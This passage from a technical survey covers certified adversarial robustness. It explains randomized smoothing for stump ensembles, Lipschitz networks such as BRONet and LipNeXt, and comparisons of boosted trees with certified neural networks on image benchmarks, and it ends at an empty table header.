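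Sorting thousands of values for every unit would make training slow. Zhang and colleagues therefore give the largest value the weight 1 − ρ, the next (1 − ρ)ρ, the next (1 − ρ)ρ², and so on. The program can then estimate the weighted sum without sorting, by deleting each value at random with probability ρ and taking the maximum of the rest. For example, if the values are 0.8 and 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5. Random deletion gives 0.8 half of the time, 0.4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.5.

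Certifying SortNet on the whole CIFAR-10 test set took about 8 seconds, whereas α,β-CROWN may take 1,000 seconds on a single image for a ReLU network. For the image datasets with more classes, Zhang and colleagues put a small ReLU network on top of SortNet and certified that part with IBP. Melis and colleagues found that SortNet certified more CIFAR-10 images than any ReLU network they compared at ε = 8/255, but fewer than most of them at ε = 2/255.

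## Certificates when the total change is limited

Under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, the limit applies to the combined change across all features, which makes exact verification NP-complete even for stump ensembles. An ℓ∞ certificate also holds under both norms, because no feature can change by more than the total, but only at the same radius. The boosted trees that Andriushchenko and Hein certified at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 are therefore safe against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.3, but perhaps not against ℓ2 changes of 0.8.

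Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks avoid the search by changing the model so that a short formula gives the certified radius. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Lipschitz networks limit how fast the class scores can change.

### Majority answers under noise

Smoothing starts from an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier. Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning class when random noise is added to the input. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) uses two kinds of noise, one for each norm. Both certificate formulas require p to be above ½.

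| Norm | Noise added to each feature | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Gaussian with standard deviation σ | σΦ⁻¹(p) |
| ℓ1 | uniform between −λ and λ | 2λ(p − ½) |

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the ℓ2 radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

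The Gaussian formula comes from the worst possible base classifier, which has a flat decision boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side of a flat boundary, the input is 1.28σ from the boundary. Moving the input onto the boundary reduces the share to 50%, which is no longer a majority. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other base classifier with the same p can lose its majority after a smaller move.

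For uniform noise, the noisy copies fill a cube with sides of length 2λ around the input. If the input moves by δ, the cube moves with it, and at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of the new cube's volume lies outside the old one. The probability p can't fall by more than this, so it stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖₁ is less than 2λ(p − ½). With λ = 1 and p = 0.9, the ℓ1 radius is 0.8.

More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the input harder to recognise, which usually lowers p. The user therefore has to choose a noise level that suits the radius they want to certify.

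### What sampling costs

For a neural network, nobody can compute p exactly, so the program estimates it from random samples. The certificate must use a lower confidence limit on p, and this limit stays below 1 even if every sample gives the same answer. With n identical answers and 99.9% confidence, the limit is the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.001. For 100,000 samples this is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8. The ℓ2 radius therefore can't exceed 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25, however robust the network is. A million samples would only raise the maximum to about 4.3σ.

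This problem barely affects uniform noise. Its radius is at most λ even when p is exactly 1, and 100,000 identical answers are enough to certify a radius of 0.9999λ.

The guarantee is also probabilistic. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of error, so a test set of 10,000 images may contain about ten radii that are too large. If the samples don't establish a clear majority, the program abstains. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that certification takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image, so most published evaluations cover at most 1,000 images.

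### Exact smoothing for stumps

Horváth and colleagues removed the sampling for stump ensembles. Their ensembles average the outputs of M stumps, each between 0 and 1, and predict class 1 if the average is above 0.5. Stumps that split on the same feature receive the same noisy value, so the method first groups them by feature. The groups' outputs are independent because the noise on different features is independent.

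Take the input (0.6, 0.4) with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25 and three stumps. A1 gives 0.2 if x₁ is at most 0.35 and 0.9 otherwise. A2 gives 0.7 if x₁ is at most 0.85 and 0.3 otherwise. B gives 0.2 if x₂ is at most 0.15 and 0.8 otherwise. Each threshold is one standard deviation from the input, so the normal distribution gives these probabilities:

| Noisy x₁ | Probability | A1 + A2 | Total if B gives 0.2 (15.9%) | Total if B gives 0.8 (84.1%) |
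|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.35 | 15.9% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.35 to 0.85 | 68.3% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| above 0.85 | 15.9% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The ensemble predicts class 1 when the total is above 1.5. Only the totals 1.1 and 1.4 are below that, and each has a probability of 0.159 × 0.159, or 2.5%. So p is 0.95, and the certified radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 0.41.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so the program can't list them all. Horváth and colleagues round every stump's output to a multiple of 1/100, which leaves at most 100M + 1 possible totals. They keep one probability for each total and update these probabilities one feature at a time, adding the probabilities of combinations that reach the same total. This dynamic programming method gives the exact p for the rounded ensemble. Certifying about 2,000 images of 2s and 6s with more than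 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds.

Horváth and colleagues also certified the same stumps by sampling. The table shows certified accuracy for telling 1s from 5s with σ = 0.5. The ceilings follow from the confidence limit explained above.

| Samples per image | Radius ceiling | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 90.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 92.5% | 85.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
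| 10,000 | 1.60 | 92.9% | 86.9% | 75.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 93.0% | 87.3% | 78.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact | – | 93.0% | 87.5% | 79.0% | 65.3% | 40.5% |

Up to a radius of 1.5, sampling with 100,000 samples certifies less than one percentage point fewer images than the exact method. The exact method's advantages there are speed and a guarantee without statistical error. At a radius of 2.0, it certifies 65.3% of the images, while sampling certifies none. Under the ℓ1 norm, with λ = 4, the gap is small even at a radius of 3.5, where the exact method certifies 75.1% and sampling with 100,000 samples certifies 74.6%.

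Exact smoothing still depends on computer arithmetic. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy on 2s and 6s drops from 73.0% at radius 1.5 to zero at 2.0. Certifying a radius of 2.0 requires p within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, close to the limit of double precision, so the drop probably comes from rounding rather than from the stumps.

The method certifies the smoothed classifier, so users have to deploy it instead of the original ensemble. It also can't handle arbitrary ensembles of deeper trees, because trees that share some features but not others can't be split into independent groups. Horváth and colleagues consider this a minor limitation, since Wang and colleagues had found deeper trees much harder to certify than stumps in these norms.

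### Training stumps for noise

A stump trained on clean data may fail when its inputs are noisy. Horváth and colleagues therefore count each training point on both sides of a split, weighted by the probability that noise puts it on each side. In the earlier example of six borrowers, with a threshold of 0.50 and Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, the borrower at 0.48 counts as 0.58 on the left and 0.42 on the right. With these weights, borrowers who repaid make up 15% of the left leaf and 86% of the right leaf. The stump returns these shares as its outputs, whereas ordinary training would return 0 and 1. The method picks the threshold with the lowest entropy, a measure of how mixed the two leaves are. Horváth and colleagues proved that the threshold and outputs together maximise the likelihood of the labels under noise.

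The basic version trains one stump per feature, discards those that separate the classes poorly, and gives the rest equal weight. Two boosted versions optimize directly for a chosen radius.

The first, RobTreeBoost, adapts gradient boosting. For σ = 0.25 and a target radius of 0.25, p must be at least 0.84. For a point of class 1, this means that at least 84% of the noisy scores must be above 0.5, so the score at the 16th percentile must be above 0.5. RobTreeBoost measures the error at this percentile and adds stumps to reduce it. Ordinary boosting uses only the score of the clean input.

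RobAdaBoost combines 20 smoothed stump ensembles by a weighted vote. After training each ensemble, it gives more weight to the points that the ensemble fails to certify. The combination's certified radius is the largest radius at which ensembles with more than half of the total voting weight are certified. For example, if three equally weighted ensembles have radii of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the combination's radius is 0.3.

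### Results on two-class tasks

The table compares both kinds of training with the earlier method of Wang and colleagues, which trains stumps on a bound from their approximate knapsack verifier. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent, except in the column for ordinary training, which gives only clean accuracy. All features lie between 0 and 1, and the shoe images come from Fashion-MNIST.

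| Norm | Task | Radius | Smoothed, boosted | Smoothed, basic | Knapsack bound | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Breast cancer | 1.0 | 100.0 / 83.9 | 100.0 / 81.0 | 98.5 / 64.2 | 99.3 |
| ℓ1 | Diabetes | 0.05 | 77.9 / 72.1 | 76.0 / 69.5 | 72.7 / 68.2 | 74.7 |
| ℓ1 | FMNIST shoes | 0.5 | 87.2 / 84.2 | 85.8 / 83.3 | 87.6 / 67.8 | 95.0 |
| ℓ1 | MNIST 1 vs 5 | 1.0 | 99.3 / 98.1 | 96.6 / 94.1 | 95.5 / 83.8 | 99.1 |
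| ℓ1 | MNIST 2 vs 6 | 1.0 | 96.6 / 94.1 | 96.3 / 93.9 | 92.3 / 66.5 | 96.0 |
| ℓ2 | Breast cancer | 0.7 | 100.0 / 82.5 | 100.0 / 75.2 | 91.2 / 60.6 | 99.3 |
| ℓ2 | Diabetes | 0.05 | 79.9 / 71.4 | 77.3 / 68.2 | – | 74.7 |
| ℓ2 | FMNIST shoes | 0.4 | 91.0 / 84.5 | 86.8 / 81.2 | 75.5 / 51.5 | 95.0 |
| ℓ2 | MNIST 1 vs 5 | 0.8 | 99.2 / 96.3 | 95.8 / 91.6 | 95.6 / 63.4 | 99.1 |
| ℓ2 | MNIST 2 vs 6 | 0.8 | 96.3 / 89.6 | 96.3 / 89.6 | 86.3 / 23.0 | 96.0 |

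Smoothing has the higher certified accuracy in every row that allows a comparison. The largest gain is for 2s and 6s at an ℓ2 radius of 0.8, where certified accuracy rises from 23.0% to 89.6% and clean accuracy rises by ten points. Only the shoes have clearly lower clean accuracy than with ordinary training.

The model, the training and the verifier all changed at once, so the table can't show how much each contributed. The knapsack verifier is incomplete, so some of the images it failed to certify may still be robust. A separate test on the breast cancer dataset with σ = 1 shows that training matters. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was 86.1% for stumps trained on the exact noise probabilities, 75.2% for stumps trained on random noisy samples, and 25.5% for stumps trained on clean data.

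The 25.5% also indicates how uneven the breast cancer test set is. Under noise, the stumps trained on clean data gave nearly every record the same class, which suggests that this class holds 25.5% of the records and that always predicting the other class would be 74.5% accurate. Both results for the knapsack bound fall below this baseline. The basic smoothed stumps barely exceed it at an ℓ2 radius of 0.7, while the boosted stumps exceed it by eight points.

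The diabetes results also need caution because the test set has only about 154 records, so the ℓ1 gain from 68.2% to 72.1% amounts to six people. The image tasks have around 2,000 test images each, and their gains are far too large to be due to chance.

Under the ℓ1 norm, heavier noise can extend the radius with surprisingly little loss of accuracy. With λ = 8, basic smoothed stumps certified 87.4% of the 1s and 5s at a radius of 4.0, more than the knapsack method certified at 1.0. Many of the stumps' thresholds lie outside the range of the pixel values. If λ = 2 and the threshold is 2, a black pixel with value 0 can never exceed the threshold after noise is added, while a white pixel with value 1 does so a quarter of the time. Any pixel that exceeds it must therefore be white. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so it cannot give the same certainty, and Horváth and colleagues found no similar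 effect for ℓ2.

### Numbers and categories together

Many tables contain categorical features, such as occupation or marital status, for which a small numerical change has no meaning. Horváth and colleagues certify predictions against simultaneous changes to both kinds of feature: a bounded ℓ1 or ℓ2 change to the numerical features and arbitrary changes to a fixed number of categorical ones.

They add noise only to the numerical features. For the categorical features, they adapt Wang and colleagues' method for the ℓ0 norm, which adds up the most harmful single-feature changes. They then shift the whole distribution of totals by this sum and compute p from the shifted distribution.

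For example, suppose a fourth stump, for occupation, joins the three above and gives 0.625 for the applicant's occupation and 0.375 for the worst alternative. The total of all four must exceed 2, so the first three must contribute more than 1.375. Only their total of 1.1 is too low, which gives p = 0.975 and a radius of 0.49. If the attacker may change the occupation, the first three must contribute more than 1.625. Their total of 1.4 is then also too low, and the radius drops to 0.41.

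Each cell of the next table gives certified accuracy in percent at ℓ2 radii of 0, 0.5 and 1.0, averaged over five train-test splits. A radius of 1.0 equals a change of one standard deviation in a single numerical feature. The classifiers predict whether income exceeds $50,000 (Adult), whether a borrower will default (Credit), whether a patient needs a biopsy (Mammography) and whether a client will open a term deposit (Bank). The accuracies are balanced, meaning they average the results for the two classes, so a constant classifier scores 50%.

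| Data set | Numerical features only | Both kinds, no category changed | Both kinds, one category changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 74.3 / 42.3 / 13.7 | 77.9 / 68.0 / 48.4 | 66.2 / 52.8 / 33.1 |
| Credit | 59.4 / 39.6 / 19.5 | 65.3 / 62.1 / 53.3 | 48.2 / 42.1 / 35.4 |
| Mammography | 61.7 / 51.5 / 9.4 | 78.1 / 76.4 / 48.4 | 46.7 / 36.5 / 7.7 |
| Bank | 73.1 / 47.7 / 17.9 | 69.9 / 57.0 / 39.6 | 53.6 / 40.1 / 21.7 |

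Categorical features make the models much more robust to numerical changes, as long as an attacker can't alter the categories. If the attacker can alter one category, much of this benefit is lost, and at a radius of 0.5 only Adult stays above the 50% that a constant classifier achieves. Anyone using such a certificate therefore needs to decide which categories an applicant could realistically falsify.

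Balanced clean accuracy on Credit depends on the choice of split. It was 74.1% on the single split in Horváth and colleagues' main results, almost nine points above the average over five splits. On Adult, the two figures differ by less than half a point.

Under the ℓ1 norm, accuracy falls more slowly. On Adult, it falls from 76.9% to 73.6% at a radius of 1.0 with no category changed, and from 59.7% to 56.8% with one category changed. The method also works without numerical features. On a mushroom data set with 22 categorical features, ordinary (not balanced) accuracy was 90.6% on clean data, and certified accuracy was 87.1%, 81.2% and 70.5% with one, two and three features changed.

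### Lipschitz networks for the ℓ2 norm

Lipschitz networks also exist for the ℓ2 norm, and their certificates likewise take only a single pass through the network. Here L limits how far the whole score vector can move, measured in the ℓ2 norm, and the certified radius is

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

The √2 appears because the smallest change in the score vector that closes the gap lowers the highest score and raises the second-highest by equal amounts. With scores of 0.7 and 0.1 and L = 1, the radius is 0.6/1.41 = 0.42.

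Every ordinary ReLU network has some finite L, but it is usually large and unknown. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid value for L, but it is often far too high. A large score gap alone does not guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which a standard network had a gap of 10.2, yet a perturbation of about 0.07 closed it. A Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

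The usual solution is to build layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Such layers have L = 1, and so does any chain of them. BRONet, which Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduced, builds each matrix from an unrestricted matrix V:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

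This is a reflection. For example, if V is the single column (1, 1), W turns (3, 4) into (−4, −3), and both have length 5. Training can adjust V freely because W is orthogonal for every V of full rank. For images, BRONet applies the same formula to each frequency of a Fourier transform, which makes the whole convolution orthogonal.

LipNeXt updates the orthogonal matrices directly instead of computing them from other parameters. It also replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some of the image's channels by one position without changing their length. Both operations take little compute, which let Hu and colleagues train networks with up to two billion parameters.

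Such networks also need special training, because a network with L = 1 and tiny score gaps has useless certificates. BRONet's loss encourages a moderate gap for every image and reduces the weight of images whose gap is already large, so the network uses its limited capacity on the others.

Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, a common way to estimate a layer's limit, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small. Small errors also multiply across layers, so if each of 32 layers stretches its input by 0.1% more than assumed, the radii are about 3% too large. LipNeXt approximates its updates and trains with low-precision numbers, correcting the matrices once per pass through the data. Its guarantee is deterministic in theory but depends in practice on the arithmetic of the whole program.

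### Current scores on images

The table gives accuracies in percent. The radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. "Generated" means training also used images made by a diffusion model. AOL is an older Lipschitz network from 2022.

| Data set | Network (parameters) | Generated | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL (136 million) | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
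| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (68 million) | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (64 million) | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (256 million) | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (68 million) | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (512 million) | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet (68 million) | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
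| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt (512 million) | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| TinyImageNet | BRONet (75 million) | no | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| TinyImageNet | LipNeXt (256 million) | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet (86 million) | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2 billion) | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, adding generated training images improves certified accuracy more than switching from BRONet to LipNeXt. The added images raise BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 12 points, while LipNeXt, at a similar size and without them, scores 3.4 points higher than BRONet. Among networks trained without generated images, the older AOL has the highest certified accuracy at that radius, but its clean accuracy is about ten points lower.

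Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz networks, and its lead over them doesn't extend to smoothing. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, a LipNeXt model trained for that radius has a certified accuracy of 22.4% and a clean accuracy of 41.0%. The smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues reached 37% certified accuracy and 57% clean accuracy on 500 test images. Sampling error can't explain the gap of almost 15 points in certified accuracy.

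Hu and colleagues report that diffusion denoisers have further improved smoothing. A denoiser removes most of the added noise before an ordinary classifier sees the image. The denoiser and classifier together form a new base classifier, so the same radius formula applies. Smoothing therefore remains more accurate at this radius on ImageNet, if a small chance of error and thousands of passes per image are acceptable. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% error rate is too high for security-critical uses, which is the main argument for a Lipschitz network.

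We can't rank stumps against networks from these scores, because the tasks differ. Smoothed stumps score 89.6% at telling 2s from 6s, where always giving the more common answer scores 51.9%. The networks sort colour photographs into 10 to 1,000 classes, and always giving the same answer on CIFAR-10 scores 10%. The stumps' radius of 0.8 is larger than BRONet's 0.42, but this doesn't show that they are more robust, because the two digits may be further apart than photographs of different classes. A fair test would train a Lipschitz network and a smoothed network on the same 2s and 6s, then certify all three models at an ℓ2 radius of 0.8.

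## Comparing the two on image benchmarks

In 2019, Andriushchenko and Hein compared certified trees with certified networks under the ℓ∞ norm, which is also used for all radii below. Their boosted trees were certifiably robust on more images than most of the networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but a network trained with IBP was already ahead on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks now lead by about 6 percentage points on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10. Trees do better on digits than on photographs because most pixels in digit images are nearly black or nearly white, so small changes rarely push them across a threshold.

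### The 2019 comparison

Andriushchenko and Hein regarded their method as best suited to tabular data, but research on certified networks had no established tabular benchmarks, so they compared trees and networks on images. To handle ten classes, they trained one boosted ensemble per class to separate that class from the other nine. The model predicts the class whose ensemble gives the highest score.

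A real attacker has to use the same perturbation against all ten ensembles, but training uses the worst perturbation for each one separately. The sum of these separate losses is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. Using this sum also lets the ten ensembles train independently.

The trees had up to 30 levels for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (FMNIST, small grey images of clothes, shoes and bags) and up to 4 for CIFAR-10. Every leaf had to hold at least 100 training examples, so even the deepest trees had only a tiny fraction of the roughly one billion splits that 30 levels allow. The final models had 37 trees per class for MNIST and 52 for FMNIST. Andriushchenko and Hein also trained on copies of the images shifted by one pixel horizontally and vertically.

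They took the network results from earlier papers. All the networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Gowal and colleagues trained theirs with IBP. Wong and Kolter, and later Wong and colleagues, used a linear relaxation. Xiao and colleagues trained theirs to have more stable ReLUs, Croce and colleagues enlarged the regions in which the network is linear, and Dvijotham and colleagues trained a second network to produce the bounds.

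The comparison leaves out randomized smoothing, which is competitive only at small ℓ∞ radii. Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that smoothing can't give useful ℓ∞ certificates beyond a radius on the order of 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. For MNIST, with 784 pixels, this is about 0.036, far below the 0.3 tested here.

The table converts all the published errors to accuracies, in percent. The upper limit is the accuracy under attack.

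| Data set | ε | Model | Clean | Upper limit | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | Wong and colleagues | 86.48 | 73.84 | 73.08 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Xiao and colleagues | 97.33 | 92.05 | 80.68 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Boosted trees | 97.32 | 87.54 | 87.54 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Gowal and colleagues | 98.34 | 93.88 | 91.95 |
| FMNIST | 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 78.27 | 68.37 | 65.47 |
| FMNIST | 0.1 | Croce and colleagues | 85.50 | 73.40 | 69.30 |
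| FMNIST | 0.1 | Boosted trees | 85.85 | 76.83 | 76.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Xiao and colleagues | 40.45 | 26.78 | 20.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wong and colleagues | 28.67 | – | 21.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Boosted trees | 41.54 | 25.31 | 25.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Dvijotham and colleagues | 40.62 | 32.32 | 29.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Gowal and colleagues | 49.49 | 34.77 | 32.04 |

The trees rank second of four in certified accuracy on MNIST, first of three on FMNIST and third of five on CIFAR-10. The upper limits help distinguish real differences in robustness from differences caused by loose verification. On FMNIST, attacks bring both networks below the trees' certified accuracy of 76.83%, so the trees are more robust than either network, not just easier to certify. For the same reason, the trees are more robust than the network by Wong and colleagues on MNIST.

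The network by Gowal and colleagues is more robust than the trees on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, because its certified accuracy exceeds the trees' upper limit. The network by Dvijotham and colleagues is also more robust on CIFAR-10, although its clean accuracy is about one percentage point lower. The comparison with the network by Xiao and colleagues is undecided on both datasets, because the trees' accuracy lies between the network's lower and upper limits.

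Of the three data sets, only FMNIST has no network trained with IBP in the table. On MNIST, the IBP network certified 11 points more than the next best network, so the trees may well rank first on FMNIST because the table has no IBP network to compare them with.

The result also depended on how the trees were trained. On FMNIST, boosted trees trained with the four-case rule of Chen and colleagues had almost the same clean accuracy, 85.6%, but a certified accuracy of only 34.9%. Those trees had at most eight levels, which may explain part of the gap.

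### Network scores in 2026

The next table adds newer networks. AD-CERT trains a network to imitate an adversarially trained one while lowering an IBP loss, and SortNet limits how much any perturbation can change its scores. The results for AD-CERT, SortNet and CC-DIST come from Melis and colleagues. The retuned networks come from Kaulen and colleagues, who tried 300 settings for each training method on each task. The contest network is the standard-width network Ladner and colleagues used in the 2026 verification contest. All accuracies are in percent.

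| Data set | ε | Model | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | SortNet | 99.01 | 98.14 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25 | 98.53 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Boosted trees (2019) | 97.32 | 87.54 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | SortNet | 98.46 | 93.40 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85 | 93.98 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | IBP, retuned | 98.52 | 94.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 81.96 | 64.11 |
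| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CC-DIST | 81.55 | 64.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Contest network | 83.54 | 66.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Boosted trees (2019) | 41.54 | 25.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | IBP, retuned | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | SortNet | 25.69 | 18.18 |
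| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CC-DIST | 43.78 | 27.88 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06 | 28.19 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75 | 30.67 |

On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the best networks have a robust error of 6%, about half the trees' 12.5%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 15 points higher than the trees', and its clean accuracy is 13 points higher. Kaulen and colleagues tuned their settings on the test images, which slightly inflates their networks' results, whereas Andriushchenko and Hein tuned on a separate validation set. This difference in tuning is too small to explain the gaps.

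Differences among the networks are often much smaller. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds, the standard deviation was as high as half a point, so they disregard differences smaller than that. By that standard, retuned IBP and AD-CERT are tied on MNIST at 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while SortNet's lead at 8/255 is large enough to count. SortNet does poorly on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, so a good score at one radius is weak evidence of a good score at another.

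Much of the networks' lead over trees dates back to the IBP network in the 2019 table, which was already 4.4 points ahead on MNIST and 6.7 points ahead on CIFAR-10. Retuned IBP now leads by 6.5 and 10 points, respectively. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP-based certified training has made only marginal progress at larger radii since it was introduced, and suspect that it has reached a performance barrier on MNIST at radius 0.3.

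The tree figures are from 2019, so the table compares them with networks that had up to seven more years of development. Guo and colleagues and Calzavara and colleagues have since improved tree training, but they tested it on two-class image tasks, so their results can't be used to update the ten-class rows. FMNIST lacks a newer network figure because neither Melis and colleagues nor Kaulen and colleagues used that data set. With 76.83% on FMNIST, the trees beat two networks of their time, but they might not beat a current one.

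### Why pixel thresholds work on digits

Most MNIST pixels are fully black (0) or white (1). The robust trees for 2s and 6s place almost all their thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, so a perturbation of 0.3 cannot move a black or white pixel across these thresholds.

If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1 and every threshold lay strictly between 0.3 and 0.7, no allowed perturbation could change any split, and certified accuracy would equal clean accuracy. For the ten-digit trees, certified accuracy is almost ten points lower, so the attacker must be exploiting grey pixels, such as those at the edges of pen strokes, or the few thresholds outside that range.

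This also explains how a radius of 0.3 can be reasonable for MNIST, although it is nearly ten times the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10. Black and white pixels are at opposite ends of the scale, so an attacker would need a radius of 0.5 to turn every pixel the same grey and make all images identical.

### Why they fail on photographs

In a photograph, pixel values are spread over the whole range, so any threshold has many values close to it. If a pixel's brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 6% of images have a value close enough to any given threshold to cross it at a radius of 8/255. If a tree tests four such pixels independently, an attacker can change the result of at least one test for about 23% of images. Real pixels are neither independent nor evenly spread, but the same problem arises, and an attacker can target many trees at once in an ensemble.

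Trees also struggle with unaltered photographs. A cat may appear anywhere in the picture, in any colour and from any angle, so one pixel's brightness is weak evidence of whether a cat is present. A convolutional network can use the same filter to detect an ear anywhere in the picture, whereas a tree has to learn separate splits for each position. Andriushchenko and Hein acknowledge that trees that split on pixel values are not the best models for computer vision, because they don't recognise an object when its position or the camera angle changes.

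A rough calculation suggests that the trees' low clean accuracy accounts for most of the gap on CIFAR-10. The trees certify 61% of the images that they classify correctly, compared with 67% for AD-CERT. If the trees had AD-CERT's clean accuracy and still certified 61% of the images they classified correctly, their certified accuracy would be about 33%, which would close seven of the 10.5 points between them. However, clean accuracy and the share of correct answers certified aren't fully separate causes, because robust training lowers clean accuracy.

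### Were certified networks no better than pixel thresholds?

Andriushchenko and Hein argued from their table that certified networks, particularly at large radii, were "so over-regularized" that they performed about as well as simple tree ensembles that test individual pixels. In an over-regularized network, the training constraints leave too little freedom to fit the data.

This was a fair description of several networks in 2019, but not of the best one. On CIFAR-10, the IBP network's clean accuracy was eight points higher than the trees', and its certified accuracy was almost seven points higher. The current scores contradict the claim more clearly, because networks no longer perform as poorly as the 2019 trees. The diagnosis of over-regularization still has some support, though, because certified training still lowers networks' accuracy a lot. AD-CERT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255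 is 20 points below that of the adversarially trained network it imitates.

The claim was about performance, and similar accuracy wouldn't show that networks had learned pixel thresholds. Two models can each get 87% of the images right for different reasons and make their mistakes on different images. A better test would be to shift the images by several pixels and measure how much accuracy each model loses. A model that relies on fixed pixels should lose a lot of accuracy, more than a network that has learned shapes.

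Zhang and colleagues found a mathematical link between thresholds and ℓ∞ robustness. A rule such as "at least two of these three pixels are bright" is equivalent to checking whether the second-largest value is above a threshold. If the pixel values are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, a perturbation of 0.3 can lower the second-largest value only from 0.9 to 0.6, so the rule still holds. SortNet was designed to compute such rules.

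SortNet is slightly behind the best ReLU networks on MNIST and well ahead of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, although one might expect its advantage to be greatest on MNIST, where pixels are mostly black or white. This isn't decisive, because there is little room for improvement on MNIST, but it suggests that sorting helps by combining learned features, which a tree that tests raw pixels can't do.

### Two-class tasks

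Trees score higher on most two-class image tasks. Trees of depth 4 certified at least 92% of the test images on four of the five such tasks that Andriushchenko and Hein tried, partly because two-class tasks are easier. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right about half the time with two equally common classes, but only a tenth of the time with ten.

A two-class certificate also has to rule out only one wrong answer. With ten classes, the correct class must stay ahead of nine others, and one close competitor is enough to prevent certification. This applies to both trees and networks, so both look more robust on two-class tasks.

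Even boosted stumps, which test one pixel at a time, reached a certified accuracy of 96.4% on the 1s and 5s and 93.3% on the signs for roadworks and a speed limit of 100. On the signs, the boosted trees relied mainly on a few pixels and ignored almost all the rest. Andriushchenko and Hein warn that shifting these images by several pixels would ruin the models' performance. The models' certificates cover changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel's brightness, and a shift can change many pixels by far more. High certified accuracy on such a task therefore doesn't show that the model has learned what the sign looks like.

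### The cost of verification

The table shows how long it took to verify each model on the full test set. The hardware differed, so only large differences matter.

| Model | Data set | ε | Verification | Time | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
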